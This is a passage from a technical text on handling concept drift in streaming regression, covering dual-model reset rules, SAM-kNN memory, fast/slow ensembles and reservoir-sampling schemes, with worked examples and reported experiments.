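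When new data arrive, both models predict before either trains. A classifier's prediction is right or wrong, but regression needs a limit $\tau$ on what counts as an acceptable error. The comparison then has four possible outcomes:

| Long-memory model | Short-memory model | Interpretation | Entry in queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | Worse | No sign of change; the short-memory model has too little data | 0 |
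| Acceptable | Equal or better | The long-memory model still meets the target and can go on learning | 0 |
| Unacceptable | Worse | Perhaps a change, but no better model is available | 0 |
| Unacceptable | Equal or better | The short-memory model is closer to the current concept | 1 |

The system keeps the latest $W$ entries in a queue. When the share of ones exceeds a threshold $\delta$, it replaces the long-memory model with a copy of the short-memory model, discarding what the long-memory model had learned from data older than the short window. The new long-memory model then continues learning. In the main experiment, data arrived one point at a time, with $W = 20$, $\delta = 0.4$ and $\tau = 1\%$. A full queue therefore triggers a reset when it contains nine ones, so after a long quiet period the earliest reset comes at the ninth point after a change.

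At that moment, more than half of the short window still predates the change. In a noise-free version of the bus example with an acceptable error of 1 minute, the copied model predicts less than 33 minutes for trips that now take 36. The short-memory model keeps improving as newer trips replace older ones in its window, so it triggers further resets at the 15th and 21st trips. Only the reset at the 21st trip leaves a model trained entirely on trips around the closed bridge.

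These quick repeats are useful after a real change, but they make the method vulnerable to noise. The queue restarts after each reset, so a 1 as its first entry would be enough to trigger another. Xu and colleagues therefore require more than $n_0 = 5$ entries before another reset. Suppose each comparison independently has a 20% chance of producing a 1 from noise alone. A queue of six entries then has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, and a full queue of 20 has a 1% chance. The minimum wait reduces false resets but does not eliminate them. *DriftSurf* (Gibbons and coauthors, 2020) addresses the same problem by following each alarm with a trial period. Its detector can be very sensitive because the trial period filters out most false alarms.

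A reset also leaves the long-memory model with very little data. If an ELM has more hidden units than training points, it can fit those points perfectly in many different ways, and most of those fits predict badly. The system therefore also keeps a plain linear regression, which it uses until the long window holds more than twice as many points as the ELM has hidden units. With 30 hidden units, the system would switch back to the ELM at the 61st point.

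The method needs little storage, which suits small computers attached to machines. It stores only the data points in the short window and keeps older information only in the long-memory model's weights. But this means it cannot go back to an old data point after a reset, even if that point would have been useful.

### The simulated turbine series

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 500 series of 2,000 points each. The inputs were nine recorded sensor signals from a gas turbine, such as the air temperature at the compressor inlet and the angle of the inlet vanes. The team used General Electric's turbine simulator to calculate the power output from these signals and an invented history of compressor efficiency. The models had to predict that power from the nine signals without seeing the efficiency.

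In 265 series, the efficiency starts at 1.0, gradually falls to 0.9, jumps to 1.1 as if after maintenance, gradually falls again and jumps a second time. These "sudden" series therefore also contain long stretches of gradual drift. In the other 235, the efficiency holds steady at 1.1, declines linearly to 0.9 and stays there. Each model had 100 points for initial training.

| Method | Mean MAPE (%) | Standard deviation across series |
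| --- | --- | --- |
| ELM, never updated | 6.799 | 3.254 |
| OS-ELM, updated at every point | 3.189 | 1.956 |
| Paired learners | 0.596 | 0.111 |
| Alternating learners | 0.562 | 0.112 |

Adding a second model and a reset rule cut the error of OS-ELM by more than four fifths. The refinements that separate alternating learners from paired learners cut it by only another 0.034 percentage points, less than a third of the standard deviation across series. With 500 series, this difference may well be real, but a plant operator would hardly notice it. The comparison was reasonably fair to paired learners, because Xu and colleagues wrote two regression versions of that method and reported the better one. They chose the settings for alternating learners on 20 of the 500 test series, but this probably mattered little, since the error stayed between roughly 0.4% and 0.8% for every setting they tried.

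The averages cover whole series, so they largely hide the first few points after each jump, where the two methods might differ most. The test was also easier than predicting for a real plant because the true power was available right after every prediction. If the readings came an hour late, the comparison of the two models would lag by an hour too.

### A memory that the learner edits

Resetting a model discards everything outside the short window, including knowledge that is still correct. After the bridge closes, rain still slows buses. *SAM-kNN* (self-adjusting memory with k nearest neighbours) tries to keep such knowledge by storing individual data points and deleting only those that the latest data contradict. Losing and colleagues designed it for classification, and *SAM-kNN Regressor for Online Learning in Water Distribution Networks* (Jakob, Artelt and colleagues, 2022) converted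 it to regression. Nearest neighbours suit this design because the stored points are the model, so deleting one changes the predictions at once, with no retraining.

New points enter the short-term memory, which grows until a shorter window would have predicted better. At each step, the method tries the current length $m$, then $m/2$, $m/4$ and so on down to a minimum length. For each window, it predicts each point from the earlier ones in that window and calculates the RMSE. It keeps the window with the lowest error. Halving keeps the number of candidates small. With the limits Losing and colleagues used, 50 and 5,000 points, there are at most seven.

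To see how this works after a sudden change, treat each prediction as the average of the earlier trips in the window. If a share $p$ of the window comes from after the change, the change adds roughly $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the mean squared error, the same expression as for a single model that has to serve two hidden conditions. Say the short-term memory holds 800 trips, the last 60 of them since the closure. The added error is then:

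| Window length | Share of new trips | Added squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| 400 | 15% | 4.6 |
| 200 | 30% | 7.6 |
| 100 | 60% | 8.6 |
| 50 | 100% | 0 |

Shortening the window makes the score worse until the window contains no old trips. A method that tried only slightly shorter windows would therefore stay at 800, but SAM-kNN also tries 50 and switches to it. It cannot switch much earlier because, with the same simplification and no noise, the window of 50 first beats the window of 800 when 48 of its 50 trips are new. The minimum window length therefore largely determines the delay.

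Losing and colleagues observed such a delay in their experiments. They explain that the method needs some new examples before it can predict the new concept reliably, and that a large stock of old examples keeps the average error low for a while. The delay was shorter when the change was larger.

### Deleting points that contradict recent data

When the window shrinks, the points that drop out become candidates for the long-term memory. The method first deletes those that conflict with the new short-term memory. In classification, a conflict is easy to define because two nearby points either share a label or don't. Two regression outputs almost always differ, so Jakob and colleagues had to define how large a difference counts as a conflict.

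They take the tolerance from the recent data. For a recent point $(x_i, y_i)$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in the short-term memory, and let $r$ be the distance to the farthest of them. The tolerance is the largest difference in output among these neighbours, with distant ones counting for less:

$$\theta = \max_{\text{neighbours } (x,\,y)} |y_i - y|\; e^{-d(x_i,\,x)/r}.$$

An old point $(x, y)$ is in conflict if it lies closer than $r$ to $x_i$ and its own weighted difference $|y_i - y|\,e^{-d(x_i,\,x)/r}$ exceeds $\theta$. The published formula for old points lacks the exponential, which looks like a misprint. The method repeats this check for every point in the short-term memory.

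Suppose rainfall is the only input, $k$ is 3, and a recent trip in 2 mm of rain took 36 minutes. Its neighbours are recent trips of 35 minutes in 1 mm, 37 minutes in 3 mm and 39 minutes in 4 mm. The farthest is 2 mm away, so $r = 2$. The weighted differences are 0.61, 0.61 and 1.10, which makes the tolerance 1.10 minutes. Four trips from before the closure then fare as follows:

| Old trip | Distance from recent trip | Weighted difference | Outcome |
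| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes in 1.5 mm | 0.5 | 4.67 | Deleted |
| 35 minutes in 2.5 mm | 0.5 | 0.78 | Kept |
| 33 minutes in 3.5 mm | 1.5 | 1.42 | Deleted |
| 38 minutes in 8 mm | 6 | Outside the radius | Kept |

The trip in 8 mm of rain is kept because no recent trip took place in such heavy rain. If the closure adds 6 minutes in all weather, that point is stale and will make the model's predictions worse in the first downpour. But if the closure affects only dry-weather traffic, the point is still accurate and useful for predicting trips in heavy rain. We can't tell from the recent data which is true. The 35-minute trip is kept because it was unusually slow for its time and happens to fit the new conditions.

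Outliers are a greater danger because points deleted from the long-term memory are lost permanently, whereas an outlier in a sliding window has no effect once it leaves the window. If the recent trip had taken 61 minutes because of a flat tyre, the tolerance would rise to 15.8, but the weighted differences of the first two old trips would rise to 24.1 and 20.2. The method would delete both, although one of them is consistent with every other recent trip nearby.

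Cleaning also applies to points already in the long-term memory. The classifier checks them against every new example. The regression algorithm, as Jakob and colleagues describe it, checks them only when the short-term window shrinks, so a stale point can stay as long as the method detects no change.

The long-term memory also has a size limit. When the classifier's long-term memory is full, clustering replaces the points of each class with half as many representative points. The regressor discards points one at a time, starting where they lie closest together, which thins out crowded regions and preserves rare conditions. If the long-term memory were filled at random, common conditions would take up most of the space.

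For each prediction, the method uses whichever of three kNN models has had the lowest error so far. One model uses the short-term memory, one uses the long-term memory and one uses both. Losing and colleagues measure the error over as many recent points as the short-term memory holds, so the measure responds faster when that memory shrinks. Jakob and colleagues define the error as an average since the start of the stream. Taken literally, this would make the choice slow to change after a long stable period, because each new error would barely move the average.

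### The water-network test

Jakob and colleagues applied the regressor to a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors. For each sensor, a model predicts the pressure from the other sensors' readings, and a large gap between the prediction and the actual reading raises an alarm. The model then adapts to the new conditions so that the system can detect further problems while a leak awaits repair. The researchers simulated ten three-month scenarios, five with a leak and five with a faulty sensor, each containing about 23,000 samples.

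SAM-kNN detected all ten faults, with 3 to 157 false alarms per scenario. Plain kNN also detected all ten, but with 11,146 to 19,216 false alarms. Linear regression gave no false alarms but missed nine of the ten faults.

The difference is very large, but both baselines were weak. Plain kNN gave a false alarm on roughly half to five sixths of all samples, so it would have appeared to detect a fault at almost any moment. Linear regression almost never raised an alarm, which suggests that the alarm limit did not suit the size of its errors. A fairer baseline would have been kNN with a short sliding window and its own alarm limit. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the improvement came from the long-term memory or from forgetting old data.

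The scenarios also did not test the main reasons for having a long-term memory. Jakob and colleagues expect the model to return to its earlier state once a leak is repaired, but each scenario contained only one fault, and the results do not include accuracy after a repair. The scoring counted whether an alarm occurred during the fault, but not how soon.

### When the long-term memory helps

In classification experiments on 13 datasets, SAM-kNN had an average error of 12.4%, against 21.0% for the next best method, a collection of decision trees that uses ADWIN to detect drift. SAM-kNN was never far behind the best method on any kind of drift, which is the strongest reason to use it on a stream whose future changes are unknown.

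On the stream with abrupt swaps, however, SAM-kNN predicted from its short-term memory alone. Its error was 5.7%, compared with 1.4% for a simpler ensemble that regularly replaces its weaker members. Limiting SAM-kNN to 1,000 stored points instead of 5,000 lowered its error to 2.6%, which suggests it had been keeping old points too long. The long-term memory helped on a different stream, which revealed a chessboard of classes one square at a time and then returned to the whole board. The old points were still correct there because the drift was virtual.

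Knowing the type of drift is not enough to predict which memory will be useful. In *Self-Adjusting Memory*, Losing, Hammer and Wersing classify the drift in both a real weather dataset and images of buildings in Venice under changing light as virtual. Yet SAM-kNN relied mostly on the long-term memory for the weather data and mostly on the short-term memory for the images.

Two recent classification studies suggest that elaborate memory management often helps little. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) examines models that read stored examples as input instead of training on them. Memory size affected accuracy substantially more than the rule for choosing what to keep, so the paper recommends tuning the size first. These models were close to their best accuracy from the start of a stream, while conventional stream learners took longer to reach theirs, except for SAM-kNN,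 which also adapts through stored examples.

*Recall or Relearn?* (2026) links the value of old data to how hard it is to relearn. On six standard artificial streams, where models stopped improving after about 200 examples, recalling stored data from earlier concepts raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points over starting afresh, compared with 2.3 points in another test. By this reasoning, the transit agency gains little from old trips if it predicts only a typical trip time, which it can estimate to within about half a minute from 30 new trips. It gains more if the model has to account for how snow affects buses.

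### Correcting a slow model with a fast one

The short-term memory can also correct the long-term one's predictions, rather than replace it or compete with it as in the examples so far. Suppose the agency keeps its old bus model and adds the average of the last ten errors to each prediction. Ten trips after the closure, the correction is the full 6 minutes, give or take about 1 minute of noise, and the predictions still use everything the old model learned about rain and rush hour. This works as long as the closure delays all trips about equally.

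*Learning, fast and slow* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, 2025) presents a more capable version of this for industrial processes. The slow part is an ensemble of neural networks, each trained on data from one operating condition, such as summer or winter demand. The fast part is a Gaussian process trained on the ensemble's most recent errors. It predicts the next error, and the system adds that prediction to the ensemble's output.

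The ensemble weights each network by how closely the current input $u$ resembles that network's training inputs, which have mean $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$:

$$D_i = (u-\mu_i)^{T}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(u-\mu_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{1/(D_i + \epsilon)}{\sum_j 1/(D_j + \epsilon)}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the squared distance to network $i$'s data, accounting for how much each input normally varies, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D_i$ is 1 for one network and 9 for another, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The rule uses only inputs, so a controller can plan ahead with it before the true output is known.

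A monitoring routine regularly compares a batch of the ensemble's errors with the errors seen on known data. If too many of the new errors exceed the 99.73rd percentile of the known errors, the routine checks whether the inputs are familiar. Unfamiliar inputs mean a new operating condition, so the system trains another network and adds it to the ensemble. If the inputs are familiar, the process itself must have changed, so the system discards the whole ensemble and starts again.

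Boca de Giuli and colleagues tested the design on a simulated district heating network with 6 inputs and 17 outputs, sampled every five minutes. They trained the first network on a week of data with heat demands between 100 and 300 kW. On a new day in the same range, its fit was 71.2%, where 100% would be a perfect match. When demand rose to between 150 and 350 kW, the fit fell to 26.3%, and the monitoring routine called for a second network, trained on another week of data. A final test covered one day in each condition:

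| Model | Fit (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Slow ensemble with fast correction | 92.9 |
| Slow ensemble alone | 69.5 |
| Gaussian process alone, recent samples only | 67.8 |
| Gaussian process alone, all samples | 60.5 |
| Plain average of the two networks | 54.1 |
| One network trained on both weeks | 42.1 |

The fast correction used at most the last 48 samples, or four hours of data. Neither part alone came close to the combined result. Keeping every sample lowered the stand-alone Gaussian process's fit and made each step about twelve times slower. The single network trained on both weeks did no better than the network trained on the second week alone, which reached 42.0%.

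Part of the advantage may come from an uneven comparison. The fast correction receives the ensemble's last four errors as inputs, while the stand-alone Gaussian processes use only the current process inputs. When temperatures change slowly, the last error predicts the next one very well, so simply adding it to the ensemble's output might have achieved much of the gain. The evidence also comes from only two simulated days, in conditions that the ensemble had already learned.

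The experiment never triggered the rule for discarding the ensemble, and Boca de Giuli and colleagues expect this to happen rarely. A bridge closure would trigger it, because the errors would jump while the hours and the rainfall looked normal. The agency would then lose two sound models of rain and rush hour because of a 6-minute detour that the fast correction could have handled.

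## How does reservoir sampling store the past, and how fast does it forget?

A long-term memory of fixed size needs a rule for what to discard once it is full. *Reservoir sampling* discards points at random, in a way that keeps the memory a fair sample of everything that has arrived so far, whereas SAM-kNN chooses by comparing stored points with one another. Reservoir sampling works even when the length of the stream is unknown. *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (Vitter, 1985) describes the standard version, Algorithm R, and credits it to Alan Waterman. Vitter had in mind records on a magnetic tape of unknown length, where a second pass to count them could be very slow.

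### Algorithm R

The reservoir holds $m$ points, and the algorithm fills it with the first $m$ that arrive. After that, it accepts point number $t$ with probability $m/t$, and an accepted point overwrites a randomly chosen stored point. To do both in one step, the program picks a random whole number from 1 to $t$. If the number is $m$ or less, the new point goes into the slot with that number; otherwise the program drops it.

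This rule gives every point seen so far the same probability, $m/t$, of being in the reservoir. The proof is by induction. After the first $m$ points, the reservoir holds all of them, and $m/t = 1$. Now suppose the claim holds after $t$ points and another one arrives. The algorithm accepts the new point with probability $m/(t+1)$, as required. An earlier point loses its place only if the algorithm accepts the new point and also picks that particular slot, which happens with probability

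$$\frac{m}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{t+1}.$$

An earlier point is therefore still in the reservoir with probability

$$\frac{m}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{t+1}\right) = \frac{m}{t}\cdot\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{m}{t+1}.$$

A reservoir with two slots receives four bus trips, A, B, C and D, in that order. The first two fill it. The algorithm accepts C with probability 2/3 and overwrites A or B at random, so the reservoir then holds AB, AC or BC with probability 1/3 each. It accepts D with probability 1/2, so each of these pairs remains with probability 1/6. If accepted, D replaces one of the two stored trips at random, which gives AD, BD and CD a probability of 1/6 each. All six pairs are therefore equally likely, and each trip is in the reservoir half the time.

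### How slowly the sample refreshes

Suppose $T$ points arrived before a sudden change and $n$ have arrived since. All of them are equally likely to be in the reservoir, so the expected share of old points is

$$\frac{T}{T+n}.$$

The capacity $m$ does not appear in this formula, so a larger reservoir refreshes just as slowly as a small one.

A sensor that sends one reading every five minutes produces 105,120 readings in a year. If the process changes at the end of that year, the next week adds 2,016 readings, and only about 1.9% of a uniform reservoir then comes from after the change. That share takes a full year to reach half, or ten years if the sensor had ten years of history before the change. Recursive least squares without forgetting adapts just as slowly. Training a model on a uniform reservoir is roughly like training it on the whole history, but takes less memory and computation.

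The algorithm accepts about $m \ln(N/t)$ points between point $t$ and point $N$, according to Vitter's formula. With 1,000 slots, that is about 19 of the 2,016 readings in the week after the change, and 693 in the second year. Some of those 693 overwrite other new readings, so only 500 slots hold new data by the end. Because acceptances become rare, Vitter's Algorithm Z saves time by drawing the number of points to skip before the next acceptance, instead of drawing a random number for every point.

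No other uniform sampling algorithm could refresh the sample faster, because a uniform sample of the entire stream gives old and new points an equal chance of being included. The old share after a change must therefore be $T/(T+n)$.

The same problem affects neural networks that learn one task after another and rehearse stored examples to avoid losing earlier skills. Kobayashi (2025), in *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling*, observes that such a network's reservoir gradually stops taking in new data. The paper proposes an adjustable acceptance probability, a chain of reservoirs ordered from quickly to slowly refreshed, and the deliberate removal of stored points that are wrong or no longer needed. Kobayashi tested the adjustable probability on a classification task with a single shift, and the full combination on simulated robot control. The paper's regression tests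 concern changes to the training method, not to the reservoir.

### Favouring recent points

Aggarwal (2006), in *On Biased Reservoir Sampling in the Presence of Stream Evolution*, starts from a similar calculation. If a stream has run for a year and a user asks about the past hour, only about 0.01% of a uniform sample is relevant. A sliding window fixes this, but it throws away all earlier history. Aggarwal's compromise makes the probability that a point is in the sample proportional to

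$$e^{-\kappa a},$$

where $a$ is the number of points that have arrived since and $\kappa$ is the *decay rate*. The effect resembles a forgetting factor of $e^{-\kappa}$ per point. But a forgetting factor gives old errors less weight inside one particular algorithm, whereas the biased sample contains fewer old points and can train any kind of model.

The algorithm accepts every new point. If a fraction $F$ of the reservoir is full, the new point overwrites a random stored point with probability $F$ and otherwise takes an empty slot. Once the reservoir is full, every arrival overwrites something, and each stored point survives with probability $1 - 1/m$. After $a$ further arrivals, a point is still there with probability

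$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^a \approx e^{-a/m},$$

so the decay rate is $1/m$. For the sensor with 1,000 slots, the old share after the change develops as follows:

| Time since the change | Uniform reservoir | Biased reservoir | Sliding window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| 1 week | 98.1% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 30 days | 92.4% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 1 year | 50% | 0% | 0% |

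The biased reservoir loses half its old readings in about two and a half days. This time is the same however long the sensor had been running before the change, because an old reading's chance of surviving depends only on the readings that arrive after the change.

Even the newest point cannot have more than a 100% chance of being stored, so a sample with decay rate $\kappa$ can hold at most $1/(1-e^{-\kappa})$ points, or about $1/\kappa$. Faster forgetting therefore requires a smaller reservoir. The algorithm can forget more slowly without extra memory by skipping some of the new points. To halve the share of old readings in 30 days instead of two and a half, the sensor's reservoir would need about 12,500 slots, or it could keep its 1,000 slots and accept only 8% of readings. A reservoir that accepts so few points fills slowly, so Aggarwal's method starts by accepting every point and lowers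 the acceptance probability in stages.

This scheme measures a reading's age by the number of readings that have arrived since, not by elapsed time. If a technician sets the sensor to report every minute instead of every five minutes, old readings disappear five times as fast, even though the process is changing no faster. Aggarwal's method therefore suits streams that arrive at a steady rate.

### Decay by the clock

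Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2019), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management*, wanted to control decay in actual time while also limiting the size of the sample. In their setting, data arrive in batches. A *decay function* $f$ specifies how quickly points should become rarer with age, starting from $f(0) = 1$, and the sample must satisfy

$$\frac{\Pr[x \text{ in sample}]}{\Pr[y \text{ in sample}]} = \frac{f(\text{age of } x)}{f(\text{age of } y)}$$

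for every pair of points. With $f(a) = e^{-\kappa a}$ and a decay rate of 0.058 per batch, a point from 40 batches ago is a tenth as likely to be in the sample as a new one. With a rate of 0.07 and batches of equal size, the old share after a change halves in about ten batches.

The user can choose the rate by deciding how long rare data should have some chance of surviving. *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management* (Hentschel, Haas and Tian, 2018), the earlier version of the work, gives the example of a city that had 1,000 data points 150 batches ago. For a 1% chance that at least one of them is still in the sample, the rate should be about 0.077. When past data are available, the user can instead try several rates and keep the one that gives the most accurate model.

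The simpler of their two algorithms is *T-TBS* (targeted-size time-biased sampling). At each step, it keeps every stored point with probability $e^{-\kappa}$ and accepts every new point with probability

$$q = \frac{m\,(1-e^{-\kappa})}{b},$$

where $m$ is the target size and $b$ the average batch size. For a target of 1,000 points, batches of 100 and a decay rate of 0.07, the sample loses about 68 points per batch when it is at its target size. Accepting 68% of each new batch replaces them. If the sample grows too large, it loses more points than it gains, so it drifts back towards the target.

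The calculation depends on knowing $b$. If batches double in size and nobody changes the setting, the sample drifts towards 2,000 points. In one simulation, batches that grew by only 0.2% at each step eventually made the sample overflow. Even with constant batches, random losses and gains occasionally produce a very large sample, and Hentschel and colleagues prove that the sample will eventually exceed any given size. They recommend T-TBS for sources such as sensors polled on a fixed schedule, where there is some spare memory.

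### R-TBS and the fractional sample

*R-TBS* (reservoir-based time-biased sampling) enforces the decay and also guarantees that the sample never exceeds $m$ points. For exponential decay, it tracks the total weight of everything seen so far. If batch $k$ contains $b_k$ points, the weight is

$$W_k = e^{-\kappa}\,W_{k-1} + b_k,$$

and a point of age $a$ is in the sample with probability

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{m}{W_k}\right) e^{-\kappa a}.$$

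With batches of 100 and a decay rate of 0.07, the total weight settles at about 1,479. R-TBS with a sample limit of 1,000 points then accepts 68% of new points, the same share as T-TBS. If the batches shrink to 50, the weight falls towards 739.6. Once it drops below 1,000, R-TBS accepts every new point and the sample shrinks with the weight. A bus strike would have this effect on the transit agency's sample. Hentschel and colleagues consider the shrinkage useful, because a very small sample is a sign that there is too little new data to retrain on and that the current model should be kept.

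A sample cannot contain 739.6 points, and rounding would break the guaranteed ratios between old and new points. R-TBS therefore stores 739 full points and one partial point, which it includes in the training data with probability 0.6, so the expected sample size is 739.6.

The partial point also lets the algorithm shrink a sample by any factor. Suppose the sample has three full points, A, B and C, and the algorithm has to halve each point's chance of inclusion, which reduces the sample size from 3 to 1.5. It picks one point at random to become partial, with a 50% chance of inclusion, then randomly keeps one of the other two as a full point and discards the last. Point A is equally likely to be full, partial or discarded, so its chance of inclusion is $\frac{1}{3}\times 1 + \frac{1}{3}\times 0.5 = 0.5$. The same holds for B and C. Hentschel and colleagues prove that no other method with the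 same exponential decay has a larger expected sample when data are scarce, and that none with the same expected sample size produces samples that vary less in size.

R-TBS can also use decay functions that fall more slowly. The experiments include one that shrinks with the square of age, $f(a) = (11/(11+a))^2$. With this function and a long history, the old share also halves in roughly ten batches, but after 50 batches it is still about 17%, compared with 3% for exponential decay at a rate of 0.07. These functions require more bookkeeping because points of different ages lose weight at different rates, so the algorithm has to track each batch separately. To limit storage, it pools the oldest points and lets them decay exponentially.

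### The nearest-neighbour test

Hentschel and colleagues compared R-TBS with a sliding window and a uniform reservoir by retraining the same kind of model on each. Their first test used a kNN classifier and artificial points from 100 classes, each clustered around its own centre. In normal mode, points from the first 50 classes were five times as common as points from the rest, and in abnormal mode the proportions were reversed. Each batch had 100 points and each sample held 1,000. The first 100 batches were normal and served to fill the samples. The stream then stayed normal for 10 more batches, turned abnormal for 10 and returned to normal.

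When the abnormal mode began, the error rose from about 15% to roughly 40% with all three samples. By the sixth abnormal batch, it had fallen to about 13% with R-TBS and with the sliding window. With the uniform reservoir, it did not recover until the normal mode returned. At that point the error with the sliding window rose to 40% again, while the error with R-TBS stayed between about 13% and 15%.

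The contents of the samples explain the difference. After ten abnormal batches, the window contained no normal data, while the uniform reservoir was still about 92% normal. The R-TBS sample, with a decay rate of 0.07, was about half normal.

In a longer test, the two modes alternated every ten batches. Hentschel and colleagues reported the average error and the *expected shortfall*, here the average over the worst tenth of cases, across 30 runs:

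| Training sample | Average error (%) | Average over worst tenth (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-TBS, exponential decay at 0.07 | 15.3 | 21.3 |
| R-TBS, squared decay | 14.2 | 23.7 |
| Sliding window | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| Uniform reservoir | 25.4 | 34.8 |

R-TBS was only slightly more accurate than the window on average, but its error in bad periods was about half as large. Other decay rates between 0.05 and 0.10 gave similar results, so the advantage does not depend on careful tuning.

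The classes stayed in the same places, and only their frequencies changed. The drift was therefore mostly virtual and old points were rarely wrong, so the test favours any method that keeps old data.

### The linear-regression test

The regression test was harder because the relation between inputs and output changed. The output was $y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, and both inputs were uniform between 0 and 1. The coefficients $(b_1, b_2)$ were $(4.2, -0.4)$ in normal mode and $(-3.6, 3.8)$ in abnormal mode. Batches again had 100 points, the samples held 1,000 points, the modes alternated every ten batches, and the decay rate was 0.10.

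The mean squared error was 3.28 with R-TBS, 3.98 with the sliding window and 4.41 with the uniform reservoir. Over the worst tenth of cases, it was 8.16, 10.65 and 11.17, respectively. A model that always knew the current coefficients would have had a mean squared error of 1, the best possible result.

We can work out where the error comes from. If a share $s$ of the sample belongs to the wrong mode, the fitted coefficients are a weighted mean of the two sets, and the expected squared error is about

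$$1 + 9.8\,s^2.$$

Just after the first change, every sample contains only normal data and the error is about 10.8. By the tenth abnormal batch, only a tenth of the sliding window is normal, and its error should be down to 1.1. The R-TBS sample is still 41% normal, and its error is about 2.6. When the normal mode returns, the window contains only abnormal data and its error jumps back to 10.8, while the R-TBS sample is only 63% abnormal and its error is 4.9. R-TBS fits the current mode less well, but its error rises less when the mode changes back.

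That trade-off helps only if the old mode returns. By the same formula, if the abnormal mode had been permanent, R-TBS would have accumulated over 40% more extra error than the window during the recovery. Hentschel and colleagues did not test a permanent change. Even their single abnormal event ended after ten batches. Their last experiment used a dataset from research on recurring conditions, a stream of 1,500 newsgroup messages with a simulated reader whose interests change every 300 messages. The error rate on those messages was 26.2% with R-TBS, 28.7% with the window and 29.1% with the uniform reservoir.

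Raising the sample limit to 1,600 points showed that more data can make a model worse. The R-TBS sample stopped growing at 1,051 points, because old points decayed as fast as new ones arrived, while the window and the uniform reservoir filled up. The window now always included some data from the previous mode, which cut its error over the worst tenth to 5.86, about the same as the 6.01 for R-TBS. But its average error rose to 4.16, compared with 3.43 for R-TBS. When the modes alternated every 16 batches, the length of the window, the window's error again swung widely.

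Hentschel and colleagues also compared R-TBS with two online methods that store no old data. *Online gradient descent* moves the coefficients one step in the direction that reduces the error on the latest batch. The *proximal* method refits the model to the latest batch but adds a penalty for moving far from the previous coefficients. They compared these methods on the stream described above and on a second one with milder changes and 198 additional coefficients that stayed constant:

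| Method | MSE, 2 coefficients and large changes | MSE, 200 coefficients and mild changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-TBS | 3.28 | 1.39 |
| Proximal method | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| Online gradient descent | 3.05 | 6.82 |

On the first stream, both online methods had a lower error than R-TBS. The proximal method learned the new coefficients from a single batch, which is easy with 100 points and only two coefficients. On the second stream, each batch had fewer points than the model had coefficients, so the online methods had to rely partly on the previous coefficients, and R-TBS did better with its 1,000 stored points. This fits the argument of *Recall or Relearn?* that old data are more useful when a concept is hard to relearn, although R-TBS also benefited here because most of the coefficients stayed the same after each change.

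### When the data respond to the sample

The proof for Algorithm R assumes that the stream does not depend on which points the algorithm stores. This assumption can fail even when nobody is trying to break it. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of navigation apps, which estimate congestion from a sample of drivers and then send other drivers along faster routes, changing the traffic they are measuring.

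*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies the worst case, in which an adversary sees the whole sample after every step and then chooses the next point. In one simple attack, the adversary starts with the range from 0 to 1 and sends its midpoint, 0.5. If the algorithm stores this value, the adversary repeats the step with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. Each new value is then larger than every value accepted so far and smaller than every value rejected so far. With a reservoir of 1,000 slots and a stream of 105,120 points, the algorithm accepts about 5,700 points, which are the smallest in the stream. The reservoir therefore contains only values from roughly the lowest 5% of the stream, and its median is far from the stream's median.

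The attack needs extremely fine numbers, since it halves the range at every step. It would not work on trip times recorded in whole minutes. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that when the number of distinctions that matter is limited, a large enough reservoir withstands every possible strategy. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a collection of sets of values, for example all ranges such as "between 20 and 35 minutes". A sample is *representative* if, for every set in $\mathcal{R}$, the share of the sample in that set is within $\varepsilon$ of the share of the stream. At the end of the stream, this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

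$$m \geq \frac{2\left(\ln|\mathcal{R}| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Trip times from 1 to 120 whole minutes form 7,260 ranges, such as 10 to 20 minutes. With 2,838 stored trips, there is a 99% probability that the sample's share of trips in every range is within 10 percentage points of the stream's share, however long the stream is. Getting within 5 points takes four times as many trips. Keeping the sample representative throughout the stream, not just at the end, takes only slightly more.

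Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that the adversary in this model has full access to the algorithm's internal state. Only the future random draws are hidden. Alon and colleagues later replaced $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ with the *Littlestone dimension*, which is never much larger and can be far smaller. It is the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence can force on the best possible learner. Their approach also extends from sets to numerical functions, such as the squared errors of a regression model.

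These guarantees cover only how well the sample represents the stream. If a faulty clock records 61 minutes for a tenth of all trips, about a tenth of the trips in a representative reservoir will have the same error, and an adversary who can insert false records doesn't need to defeat the sampling. The guarantees also don't protect against a sudden change. One week after the sensor's process changed, a reservoir with 98% old readings still accurately represents the stream as a whole.

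## How are similar historical points chosen to train a new model?

After a sudden change, most points in a representative sample of past data come from a concept that no longer holds. If the bridge that closed today also closed for a month last year, trips from that month are a better guide to today's traffic than yesterday's trips. A system that could find such points in its memory could train a useful model before much new data arrives.

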